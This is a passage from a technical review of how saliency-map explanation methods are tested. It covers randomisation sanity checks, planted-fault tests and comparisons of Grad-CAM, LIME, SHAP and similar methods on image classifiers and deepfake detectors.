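4. After each step, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

If the heatmap explains the network, the similarity should fall. The team randomised their main network, an ImageNet classifier called Inception v3, in 17 stages. The similarity measures included the rank correlation between pixel values, with and without their signs, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and gives 1 if they are identical.

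The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by the one from guided backpropagation. Their heatmaps did not change, no matter how much of the network was randomized.

Integrated gradients and Gradient × Input gave a mixed result. In their heatmaps for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible after the weights in several blocks were randomized, and the rank correlation between absolute values reflected this. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

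A model that adds up three weighted pixels shows how this can happen. The pixels are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the weights are 1, 1 and −1. Gradient × Input gives 0.9, 0.5 and −0.1. If randomisation changes the weights to −1, 1 and 1, it gives −0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Without signs, the two heatmaps are identical, because the pixels set the size of each value and the weights set only its sign. With signs, their rank correlation is −0.5. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, likewise found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the heatmap whatever the weights are.

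Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. On SSIM, its curve for Inception v3 was at the top of the plot, alongside the curves of the two methods that failed. This is partly expected, because randomising only the output layer leaves the feature maps intact and changes only the weights Grad-CAM uses to add them up.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. The heatmaps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

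The 2018 experiments did not include LIME or any other perturbation method. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) tests methods that remove parts of the input and reports that they reliably pass. They may do so almost automatically, because they use only the model's scores and have nothing to highlight once those scores stop responding to the image. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the output of a fully randomised ResNet-50 no longer depended on the superpixels, so LIME and Kernel SHAP produced flat heatmaps, which are assigned a similarity of 0 by convention.

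### Objections to the test

An untrained network isn't blank. Its random filters already respond to shapes, so its heatmap for a digit on a black background may mark the digit, which is also the right answer for the trained network. The heatmaps then match even though the explanation method works. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers test it on. They propose averaging the change in the heatmap over several tasks *t*:

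Λ(*x*) = Σₜ [φ(*f*ₜ, *x*) − φ(*f*′, *x*)] × Pr(*t* | *x*)

Here *f*ₜ is a network trained on task *t*, and *f*′ is an untrained one. The researchers then designed tasks where the heatmaps from the two networks should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test.

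Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate methods. They base this on example heatmaps that they judged by eye, though Adebayo and colleagues had warned against relying on visual inspection. The examples do show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but on ordinary photographs its heatmap may still look the same after the network's weights are randomized.

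The similarity measure causes a different problem, which Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, demonstrate for SSIM. For two patches *A* and *B* with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + *C*₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + *C*₁)] × [(2σ_AB + *C*₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*₂)]

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the second factor is close to zero. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore get nearly the best possible result without using the network. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives the plain gradient an advantage over methods with smooth heatmaps.

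Other measures, such as cosine similarity, have the opposite bias. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a vision transformer that produces its own heatmap. After full randomisation, the heatmap's cosine similarity with the original was 0.963, which suggests little change, but the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. RISE also kept a cosine similarity close to 1 while its ranking of patches deteriorated. The large constant offset in its heatmaps probably contributes. For example, the RISE-like heatmaps (0.80, 0.80, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.80, 0.80) have a cosine similarity of 0.999, although a different region scores lowest in each.

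Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random:

- If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it, so the lake should get no importance before or after randomisation.
- Strong activations in the lower layers tend to dominate the output whatever random weights follow. If one group of activations is ten times as strong as another of equal size, their formula gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of making the larger contribution to a positive sum.
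- Some networks, such as ResNet, have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When the team randomised individual layers of a ResNet-34, its 1,000 class scores remained correlated with the original ones.

They also compared the test with a removal score on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the marked patches with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and integrated gradients, almost the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. This doesn't show that guided backpropagation depends on what the model learned, since an edge filter also beat two of those three methods on Rieger and Hansen's removal score. Several of the paper's authors helped invent LRP, but their advice is sound whichever methods it favours. They recommend using randomisation to check whether a heatmap responds to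 the weights at all, but not ranking the methods that pass by how much their heatmaps change. Sarpong and Commey similarly call the test necessary but not sufficient.

### Two revised versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test so that it could compare methods. Their Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) adds noise to the image 50 times and averages the resulting heatmaps before measuring similarity. It also randomises from the input upwards, which removes the strong lower-layer activations first. With averaging, the heatmaps of gradient methods changed less under randomisation, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so most of the difference remained.

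Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure. It sorts the heatmap's values into bins, with a share *p*ᵢ of the values in bin *i*, and computes the entropy ξ = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, which is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy after full randomisation:

Efficient MPRT = [ξ(random network) − ξ(trained network)] / ξ(trained network)

A higher score is better, on the assumption that a random network should produce a more disordered heatmap than a trained one. None of the ten methods tested reached the entropy of a random heatmap, and none was consistently best across four pairings of network and dataset. Researchers have since used the score in other work, such as *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which applies it to classifiers of satellite and aerial images.

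The assumption fits LIME poorly. If a randomised network gives every altered image the same score, LIME's heatmap is flat, all its values fall into one bin and its entropy is zero. Efficient MPRT is then −1, the lowest possible value, even though a flat heatmap is the correct explanation of a constant output. Using Efficient MPRT to compare LIME with a gradient method would therefore be misleading.

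### Detectors with planted faults

Randomising a whole network is an extreme intervention. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four more specific faults and checked whether heatmaps exposed them. They tested 15 methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP but not Grad-CAM. Most experiments used a small convolutional network that distinguishes birds from dogs.

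| Fault | How they planted it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the background | Placed all birds against sky and all dogs against bamboo | Importance on the background |
| Wrong labels | Flipped the labels of 10% of the training images | Little difference from a network trained on correct labels (SSIM 0.73–0.99) |
| Reset layers | Randomised VGG-16 from the output downwards | Almost no response to the upper layers in guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and some LRP variants |
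| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other images | Often similar in appearance to heatmaps from a clothing network, but mostly with a different ranking of pixels |

The network with the first fault classified pictures of empty sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The team scored each heatmap by its structural similarity (SSIM) to an ideal one that put all importance on the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, with LIME at 0.59, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. The team also compared each heatmap with a second reference, which weighted the ideal heatmap by the method's own heatmap for the background without the animal. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against this reference, and VarGrad scored highest at 0.98.

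The team calibrated the scores against random noise, which scored almost zero. This second reference is too lenient, because the same bamboo stalks are in both pictures and an edge filter would probably score well too. A detector that had not learned the backgrounds would be a more informative comparison.

For unfamiliar inputs, the result again depended on the measure. The plain gradient's heatmaps from networks trained on clothing and on digits had an SSIM of 0.70 but a rank correlation of 0.001. The corresponding figures were 0.46 and −0.01 for LIME, and 0.81 and 0.51 for guided backpropagation.

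In the user test, 54 people rated how ready a dog-breed classifier was for sale, on a scale from 1 to 5. They saw its predictions along with heatmaps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. The median ratings for these methods, in that order, were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds, and 1, 2 and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels mainly because its predictions were wrong. They were least sure about background reliance, the fault the heatmaps exposed best. Adebayo and colleagues note that people who couldn't recognise the breeds themselves might have relied less on the predictions.

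### A watermark that matters and one that doesn't

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran the comparison missing from the background experiment. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs:

- In the *confounded* version, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a clue to the answer.
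- In the *balanced* version, it was on half the pictures of each animal and carried no information.
- In the *clean* version, no picture had a watermark.

The confounded networks did use the clue. Their AUROC was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern but 0.79 on balanced ones. If heatmaps show what a network has learned, they should assign much more importance to the watermark for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones.

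The team tested five methods: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a relative that uses several baselines), two variants of LRP, and Deconvolution, which is closely related to guided backpropagation. For each heatmap, they divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 2 when a watermark was visible and around 1 when none was, whichever version the network had trained on. The table shows what percentage of the ratio's variance each factor explains.

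| Heatmap | Watermark visible or not | Confounded or balanced training | Balanced or clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 64 | 2 | 13 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 | 13 |
| LRP-ε | 67 | 3 | 10 |
| LRP-αβ | 54 | 3 | 17 |
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 | 33 |
| Edge filter | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| The image itself | 51 | 0 | 0 |

Clark and colleagues conclude that salience, meaning brightness or contrast in the test image, drives the heatmaps, and that training plays a negligible role. The first claim has strong support, but the second goes too far, because the last column shows a clear effect of training. The methods gave the watermark the most importance in networks that had never seen one, so they responded to what the networks had learned, though not in a way that would help a user find the clue.

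To separate the effect of brightness from that of edges, the team reversed the colour code so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. This left the picture unchanged but gave a bright watermark low values. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε then assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks but showed no visible shift for the clean ones. Multiplying by the pixel value would produce this result. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance, which suggests that they respond more to edges.

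A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. In the confounded version, half the animal pictures were darker than normal and half the vehicle pictures were brighter. With four of the methods, the share of importance on the lightness channel rose with the brightness of the test image, regardless of how the network had been trained. Deconvolution instead gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened images, but only when brightness had been a clue during training. A faithful method might behave this way, but deconvolution had failed the randomisation test.

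The study's main result is limited because Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the importance values, which also made integrated gradients look insensitive in the 2018 test. In a confounded network, the watermark might consistently count as evidence for "dog", while in a balanced one its positive and negative values might cancel out. Heatmaps without signs cannot show this difference. However, users often see such heatmaps, so the result applies to common practice.

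### When every method in a ranking has the same fault

A fault common to all the methods doesn't affect their ranking. If every method doubles the importance of a bright watermark, one of them still comes first, but a user still can't tell from its heatmap whether the detector relied on the watermark. Agreement between methods is weak evidence for the same reason. Integrated gradients and LRP-ε both approximate the gradient multiplied by the input, so they can agree because they both reproduce the image.

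It is unclear how far this applies to LIME and Grad-CAM, which Clark and colleagues didn't test. LIME may be less vulnerable, because hiding a watermark that the detector ignores should leave the score unchanged. But its superpixels follow the edges in the picture whatever the detector has learned, and a grey patch in place of the watermark may affect the score. Grad-CAM multiplies by feature maps rather than pixel values, but these maps may respond strongly to a watermark that doesn't affect the verdict.

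A comparison can detect a common fault if it includes heatmaps that cannot depend on training, such as the output of an edge filter, the image itself or the same method's output on a randomised network. A more demanding check is to train a second detector on data without the suspected clue and see whether the two detectors' heatmaps differ where the clue is.

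## What the comparisons on deepfake detectors found

Three studies have each compared several explanation methods on deepfake detectors, and no method ranked first in all three. *What's wrong with this video?* (Pino, Carman and Bestagini, 2021) compared heatmaps for EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network. Gowrisankar and Thing used XceptionNet and a smaller network, MesoNet. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues, 2024) used EfficientNetV2, a successor to the network in the 2021 study.

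Most of the results come from FaceForensics++, a public collection of 1,000 real videos and 4,000 forged ones, with four classes of forgery. DeepFakes uses a neural network to put another person's face into a video, and FaceSwap does the same with computer graphics. Face2Face and NeuralTextures keep the person but change the facial expression.

The table lists the best and worst method in each test. In the noise tests, a method does well if adding faint noise to the region it marked often makes the detector classify a fake image as real.

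| Detector | Images | Score | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Face swaps | Consistency between frames | Grad-CAM | SHAP |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Face swaps | Viewers' choices | SHAP | Grad-CAM |
| XceptionNet | DeepFakes, Face2Face, FaceSwap | Noise, real frame explained | Grad-CAM | LIME |
| XceptionNet | DeepFakes, larger images | Noise, real frame explained | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
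| XceptionNet | Celeb-DF (another collection) | Noise, real frame explained | XRAI | RISE |
| MesoNet | DeepFakes | Noise, real frame explained | XRAI | RISE |
| MesoNet | Face2Face | Noise, real frame explained | LIME | Grad-CAM |
| MesoNet | FaceSwap | Noise, real frame explained | RISE | Sobol |
| EfficientNetV2 | DeepFakes, NeuralTextures | Noise, fake frame explained | LIME | RISE |
| EfficientNetV2 | Face2Face | Noise, fake frame explained | LIME | Grad-CAM++ |
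| EfficientNetV2 | FaceSwap | Noise, fake frame explained | SHAP | RISE |
| EfficientNetV2 | DeepFakes | Noise, real frame explained | Sobol | LIME |
| EfficientNetV2 | Face2Face, FaceSwap | Noise, real frame explained | Sobol | Grad-CAM++ |
| EfficientNetV2 | NeuralTextures | Noise, real frame explained | SHAP | Grad-CAM++ and RISE |

### Steady heatmaps and the ones viewers chose

Pino and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 on clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge. The model scores a video frame by frame, after software crops each frame to the face. It reached an AUROC of 0.980 on test videos.

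One study compared four heatmaps on 58 fake videos. Two of them, Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, explained the same detector. The other two were attention maps from networks with built-in attention layers. One of these networks was a version of EfficientNet-B4 that the researchers retrained with such layers, and the other was an earlier detector by Bonettini and colleagues. Each attention map describes its own network, so only Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP can be compared on the same detector.

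Pino and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP to deepfake videos. A deepfake detector has a single output, so a region that lowers the score is evidence that the face is real. Grad-CAM's ReLU step would discard that evidence, so they removed it and produced one heatmap for each verdict. For Kernel SHAP, they divided the video into volumes instead of segmenting each frame separately, so that a superpixel covering the nose in one frame still covers it in the next.

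They rejected scores that alter the image, because alteration is what the detector looks for. Instead, they measured properties of the heatmap *h* itself:

- *Consistency between frames* is the average correlation between the heatmaps of successive frames.
- *Smoothness* is the correlation between a heatmap and a copy of it shifted by 10% of the image's width or height.
- *Centredness* is the sum of *h*² over a central square with half the image's area, divided by the sum of *h*² over the whole image.

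| Heatmap | Consistency between frames | Smoothness | Centredness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Attention, retrained network | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Attention, Bonettini's network | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

Grad-CAM scored best on all three measures, but none of them involves the detector, so a fixed central blob would also do well. Grad-CAM's smoothness comes largely from its coarse grid of 12×12 cells, since a shift of 10% moves the heatmap by little more than one cell. Kernel SHAP's low consistency may also be partly because the team apparently computed its values separately for each frame, which lets random sampling change the heatmap between frames. They also describe giving each volume a single value for the whole video, which would have made the heatmap much steadier.

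The viewers preferred Kernel SHAP. Each of 67 people watched ten pairs of videos and tried to pick the fake in each pair, and 85% of the answers were correct. They then learned the right answer and saw the fake again with all four heatmaps as red overlays. They could choose any heatmaps they agreed with, or none. They chose Kernel SHAP 221 times, Bonettini's attention map 185 times, Grad-CAM 165 times and the retrained network's attention map 137 times.

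Kernel SHAP's lead was statistically significant over Grad-CAM (*p* = 0.004, against a threshold of 0.008 that allows for six comparisons) but not over Bonettini's attention map (*p* = 0.075). These tests treat the 670 answers as independent, although each viewer gave ten of them and the survey used only 20 fake videos. The preferred method also varied a lot from video to video, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Viewers included even Kernel SHAP among their choices in only a third of the answers.

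Viewers who know that a video is fake can judge whether a heatmap covers the areas that look wrong to them, but not whether the network relied on those areas. For 19 of the 20 fake videos, at least one network was confident that the video was fake, but viewers may have seen a different network's heatmap, so some heatmaps may not have explained a "fake" verdict. Pino and colleagues conclude that forensic investigators may need more than one explanation method.

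### Why removal scores fail on forged faces

Gowrisankar and Thing first tried the usual removal scores and found that they failed. XceptionNet recognised 84% of the fakes in the DeepFakes class before any pixels were replaced. The researchers then replaced the 15% of pixels that each method ranked highest, using black, random colours or blur. If the heatmaps were faithful, the share of fakes recognised should have fallen, but it rose above 84% for all five methods. Replacing the 15 highest-ranked segments, as in IROF, did not lower it either.

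The paper attributes this to the filling, which distorts the facial traces that the detector relies on. A simpler possible explanation is that a face with a black patch over one eye looks tampered with, so it may be reasonable for a tampering detector to classify it as fake.

The insertion test worked no better. XceptionNet classified none of the blurred DeepFakes images as fake, and that stayed at 0% after the top 15% of pixels were restored, whichever method chose them. On Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity deepfakes, it classified 75% of the blurred fakes as fake. Restoring pixels should have raised that share. It rose to 97% with RISE's pixels but fell to 21% with Sobol's. RISE would have ranked first on this test by a wide margin, but it ranked last on the same collection in the noise test.

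This failure may also affect the heatmaps, because perturbation methods alter faces in much the same way. According to *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025), LIME replaces regions with the image's average colour and Sobol blurs them. If replacing a cheek with the average colour raises XceptionNet's "fake" score, LIME will count the cheek as evidence that the face is real, regardless of how the intact cheek affected the score.

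### Faint noise instead of removal

The targeted-noise test leaves the face looking intact. It uses pairs of frames, one real and one forged from it, in which the face has nearly the same position:

1. Compute the heatmap for the detector's verdict on the real frame.
2. Divide the fake frame into 100 superpixels and find the one with the highest average importance in that heatmap, ignoring signs.
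3. Add noise to that superpixel only, too faint to see and optimised to make the detector answer "real".
4. Record the share of fakes that the detector still recognises. A lower share means a better explanation method.

The reasoning is that if a method has found the part of a real face that makes the detector classify it as real, changing the same part of a fake face should be an effective way to make the detector misclassify it. The next table gives the percentage of fakes the detector recognised.

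| | XceptionNet, DeepFakes | XceptionNet, Face2Face | XceptionNet, FaceSwap | MesoNet, DeepFakes | MesoNet, Face2Face | MesoNet, FaceSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.0 | 94.4 | 98.9 | 95.5 | 53.2 | 83.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 32.3 | 42.8 | 83.0 | 54.1 | 44.3 | 46.8 |
| Sobol | 53.1 | 65.6 | 88.0 | 5.6 | 29.4 | 74.3 |
| XRAI | 57.1 | 75.6 | 89.6 | 5.5 | 38.3 | 72.1 |
| RISE | 58.5 | 72.3 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 29.9 | 20.7 |
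| LIME | 61.6 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 71.7 | 19.9 | 45.9 |

On XceptionNet, Grad-CAM ranked first and LIME last in all three classes. Adding noise to Grad-CAM's region changed the detector's verdict on 62% of the DeepFakes images it had recognised, compared with 27% for LIME's region. The noise covered only about 1% of each image. Grad-CAM was also the fastest method on this network, at 2.5 seconds per heatmap. LIME took 5.6 seconds and XRAI 32.6.

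The MesoNet results are much less consistent. Gowrisankar and Thing used three versions of the network, each trained on one class of forgery, and a different method did best on each. Noise in RISE's region barely affected the DeepFakes version but caused more errors in the FaceSwap version than noise in any other method's region. The architecture and the methods' settings were the same, so the difference must come from the training and the images. The Face2Face results deserve less weight because that version missed nearly half the fakes even without added noise. The paper's text describes XRAI as the weakest method for that version, but its figures show that Grad-CAM was weaker.

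Gowrisankar and Thing argue that the ranking for a single network should be the same whatever kind of forgery it examines. Their three XceptionNet columns largely support this, since only RISE and XRAI change places, but on Celeb-DF XRAI came first. Noise reduced the share of fakes recognised there from 80.1% to 19.6% with XRAI, 21.9% with Grad-CAM, 25.2% with LIME, 27.3% with Sobol and 28.6% with RISE. These values are close together, and the XceptionNet in this test may have had different weights. The team left out MesoNet because no version trained for Celeb-DF was public, which suggests that a version of XceptionNet trained for it was public.

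Image size also affected the results. The main tests used images 256 pixels wide to suit MesoNet, although the published XceptionNet was trained on images 299 pixels wide. At the larger size, XceptionNet recognised 94.2% of the DeepFakes images without noise. With noise, the figures were 64.5% for Grad-CAM, 71.1% for Sobol, 73.7% for RISE, 75.3% for LIME and 76.6% for XRAI. Grad-CAM still ranked first, but its lead over Sobol shrank from 21 percentage points to 7, and XRAI replaced LIME in last place.

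The test did not include a randomly chosen superpixel as a control, so LIME's 61.6% could be a weak success or no success at all. The test also measures which regions make the detector easy to mislead, and these may not be the regions its prediction was based on. The plain gradient, which was not among the five methods, might do well on this test because it directly measures sensitivity to tiny changes. Gowrisankar and Thing acknowledge that the test also needs a real counterpart for every fake and may not work on detectors trained to withstand such noise.

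### Explaining the fake frame instead

Tsigos and colleagues object that the 2023 test uses heatmaps of real images, when a user wants to know why the detector called an image fake. A marked region on an untouched face also has no obvious meaning. They therefore computed the heatmap on the fake frame and added the noise to the regions it marked, which also removes the need for a real counterpart.

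The EfficientNetV2 detector recognised between 92% and 98% of the fakes in each of the four classes. For each class, the researchers took 1,270 frames from 127 test videos, divided each frame into about fifty superpixels, and added noise to the one, two or three ranked highest. The table gives the share of fakes the detector still recognised.

| | DeepFakes, one region | DeepFakes, three regions | Face2Face, three regions | FaceSwap, three regions | NeuralTextures, three regions |
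|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.924 |
| LIME | 0.735 | 0.245 | 0.484 | 0.559 | 0.197 |
| Sobol | 0.750 | 0.490 | 0.512 | 0.574 | 0.313 |
| SHAP | 0.813 | 0.450 | 0.637 | 0.543 | 0.344 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.781 | 0.571 | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.432 |
| RISE | 0.877 | 0.686 | 0.622 | 0.734 | 0.513 |

LIME was best in eleven of the twelve combinations of forgery class and number of regions. SHAP was best in the other, FaceSwap with three regions. LIME's lead was often small. On DeepFakes images, LIME was only slightly ahead of Sobol with one region but far ahead of every other method with three. On Face2Face images, its lead over Sobol was under three percentage points even with three regions.

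Tsigos and colleagues also measured how far the noise lowered the detector's score, which can fall a long way without changing the verdict. With noise in three regions of DeepFakes images, the average fall was 0.539 for LIME and 0.310 for Grad-CAM++. SHAP again narrowly beat LIME on FaceSwap images with three regions, 0.269 to 0.262.

The study tested Grad-CAM++ but not Grad-CAM, which did best on XceptionNet, so it doesn't show that LIME beats Grad-CAM. The team also averaged the Grad-CAM++ heatmaps over all the convolutional layers instead of using the last one, and the usual configuration might have done better.

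### Two rankings for one detector

Tsigos and colleagues then ran the 2023 test on their own detector, using about 150 images per class. This is the most informative part of the study because the detector and the methods stay the same while the test changes. In each cell, the first number is the share of fakes recognised after adding noise to the region marked on the fake frame, and the second is the share recognised after adding noise to the region marked on the real frame.

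| Method | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.101 / 0.367 | 0.250 / 0.473 | 0.476 / 0.599 | 0.265 / 0.299 |
| SHAP | 0.177 / 0.247 | 0.547 / 0.378 | 0.558 / 0.537 | 0.415 / 0.286 |
| Sobol | 0.335 / 0.222 | 0.324 / 0.331 | 0.571 / 0.517 | 0.388 / 0.354 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.462 / 0.329 | 0.730 / 0.486 | 0.823 / 0.605 | 0.544 / 0.456 |
| RISE | 0.538 / 0.285 | 0.527 / 0.459 | 0.714 / 0.585 | 0.544 / 0.456 |

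When the methods explained the fake frame, LIME ranked first in all four classes. When they explained the real frame, Sobol ranked first in three classes and SHAP in NeuralTextures, while LIME ranked last in DeepFakes. In the 2023 test, LIME ranked last in three classes by the average drop in the detector's output, but narrowly ranked first in NeuralTextures.

Tsigos and colleagues attribute the difference to the verdict being explained in each test. A detector may rely on different features to classify a real face as real than to classify a fake as fake. If a forger changed only the mouth, for example, the detector might classify the original as real because of its natural-looking eyes and the forgery as fake because of its mouth. The heatmap for the original would then mark the eyes and the one for the forgery would mark the mouth, and both could be faithful.

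Judging by the paper's figures, this can't be the whole explanation. If the fake frame were just the better one to explain, the other methods should have benefited too. But for SHAP, Sobol, Grad-CAM++ and RISE, noise in the region marked on the real frame misled the detector more often in 14 of the 16 cases. Only LIME did better with the fake frame in every class. This comparison assumes that both tests altered the same number of superpixels, which the paper doesn't specify.

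LIME may have had an advantage in the scoring. In the test on fake frames, the team gave LIME the same superpixels that they later altered, and took its highest-ranked ones directly. For the other methods, they averaged the heatmap over each superpixel. Sobol, for instance, worked on an 8×8 grid. If one of its cells covers half of an important superpixel and half of an unimportant neighbour, both superpixels get the same credit from that cell. LIME avoids this problem because it measures the effect of hiding the same superpixels that the noise will alter.

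When the heatmap comes from the real frame, LIME could lose that advantage because the superpixels of the two frames may not line up. This would fit the results, but the study didn't test it. Scoring every method on a second segmentation that LIME had not used would show how much the shared superpixels matter.

The small sample is another reason for caution. On Face2Face, LIME's figure was 0.250 in this sample, compared with 0.484 for three regions in the full set. Such a large gap suggests that the detector was unusually easy to mislead on this sample or that the settings differed.

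### Heatmaps as training masks

Banerjee, Das and Agarwal (2025) compared SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients by their effect on training in *On Visual Saliency Maps for Identifying Fidelity of Deepfake Detection Datasets*. They trained six convolutional networks to recognise fake faces, kept only the pixels that a method assigned positive importance, and fine-tuned the networks on the masked images.

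Integrated gradients gave the highest accuracy for all six networks trained and tested on Photoshop forgeries. For EfficientNetV2, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 91.8% with integrated gradients, 90.8% with SHAP and 86.0% with LIME. On Celeb-DF, integrated gradients was the best of the three for five of the six networks.

These gains are weak evidence of faithfulness, because fine-tuning produces a different detector, as retraining does in ROAR. If the test images were masked too, a network could also improve by using the shape of the mask, the kind of leak that Rong and colleagues identified. The experiment may help someone who wants a more accurate detector, but it doesn't show which heatmap best explains an existing one.

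### Detectors of fully generated images

Unlike a face swap, which leaves most of the picture untouched, a fully generated photograph is synthetic throughout. The evidence that it was generated may be a faint statistical pattern spread over the whole picture, so removing one region may leave much of that evidence in place.

Kuturin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On the later version of their detector, only eight of the seventeen heatmaps beat random noise on fully generated photographs, compared with twelve on locally edited ones. Perturbation methods did best on both kinds of image and attention rollout came third, while no variant of Grad-CAM beat random noise. This doesn't contradict Grad-CAM ranking first on XceptionNet, because their detector uses a vision transformer. They caution that failing to beat random noise in a sample of this size doesn't prove that a heatmap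 is uninformative.

A heatmap that combines several methods over regions of the image passed the test on both kinds of photograph. It took 12.4 seconds to compute, compared with 44.9 for occlusion. The central blob did worse than random noise on generated images.

Their work also shows that a detector can rely on evidence that no heatmap of regions can display. On the original files, their strongest model separated real from generated photographs with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. After the team converted the generated images to the file format of the real ones, the figure fell to 0.7254. The model had mostly been recognising the format. Compression leaves traces throughout an image, so a heatmap could have marked any object in the picture without revealing the problem.

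In *AI-Generated Images*, Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026) compared 16 explanation methods on four detectors of generated images. Three detectors were versions of ResNet-50 with different numbers of retrained layers, and the fourth was a vision transformer. The team measured how closely each method's heatmap matched the places people found suspicious. They asked 100 participants to click on one or two traces of AI generation in each image, using 52 generated images in total. They then drew a circle around every click and added up the circles from all participants to make a human heatmap for comparison.

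The method that best matched the human heatmap varied by detector, and also seems to depend on how the team drew that heatmap. They set the radius of its circles to 8.8% of the image size and chose a particular contrast because these values favoured individual methods least. Matches were closer on images without people. When an image showed a person, participants concentrated on the face and hands, and the detectors' heatmaps tended to differ from theirs.

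Poletti and colleagues measure plausibility, which is how well a heatmap agrees with what people find meaningful. They think the papers that introduced the methods thoroughly established their faithfulness. This assumes too much, because those papers tested other networks, and Kuturin and colleagues found no advantage for any Grad-CAM variant on their detector of generated images. A faithful heatmap would also score poorly on plausibility, as it would on other localisation scores, if the detector used traces that people can't see.

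The study also compared the methods' heatmaps with each other on 100 images. Heatmaps from Grad-CAM and related methods had cosine similarities close to or above 0.8 with each other, and LIME's were fairly similar to them. Integrated gradients and its variants formed another group, while SHAP and occlusion resembled neither group. The team had smoothed or rescaled many of the heatmaps before comparing them, which may have made some pairs look more alike.

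### How the LIME result travelled

Koudad, Bekkouche and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Deepfake Detection*, chose LIME for five detectors because Tsigos and colleagues had found it the most effective method in their 2024 study, which included none of the five. The detectors are a small vision transformer and four convolutional networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and MobileNet-V2.

The images also differ. Koudad and colleagues used 70,000 real faces and 70,000 faces generated by StyleGAN, a network that produces complete portraits, while the 2024 result came from real videos with altered faces. Koudad and colleagues also give as a reason that LIME had highlighted manipulated regions, but a fully generated face has no separate manipulated region.

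Tsigos and colleagues had warned against assuming that results for one deepfake detector apply to others. They gave the lack of evidence for this as a reason to test a newer network instead of relying on the XceptionNet and MesoNet results. LIME is a perturbation method, so it suits both transformers and convolutional networks. SHAP, RISE and Sobol do too, but Koudad and colleagues did not test them.

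They did not score LIME's explanations either. They show its output for one fake face that all five detectors classified correctly, with the eight most influential superpixels coloured. They note that the convolutional networks rely on the eyes, nose, mouth and hair, while the transformer's regions are more spread out, and they say the explanations reinforce confidence in the predictions. But LIME also marked plausible facial features for ResNet-50, one of the four convolutional networks, which classified only 61% of the test images correctly when guessing would get 50%.

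## What the large benchmarks on image classifiers found

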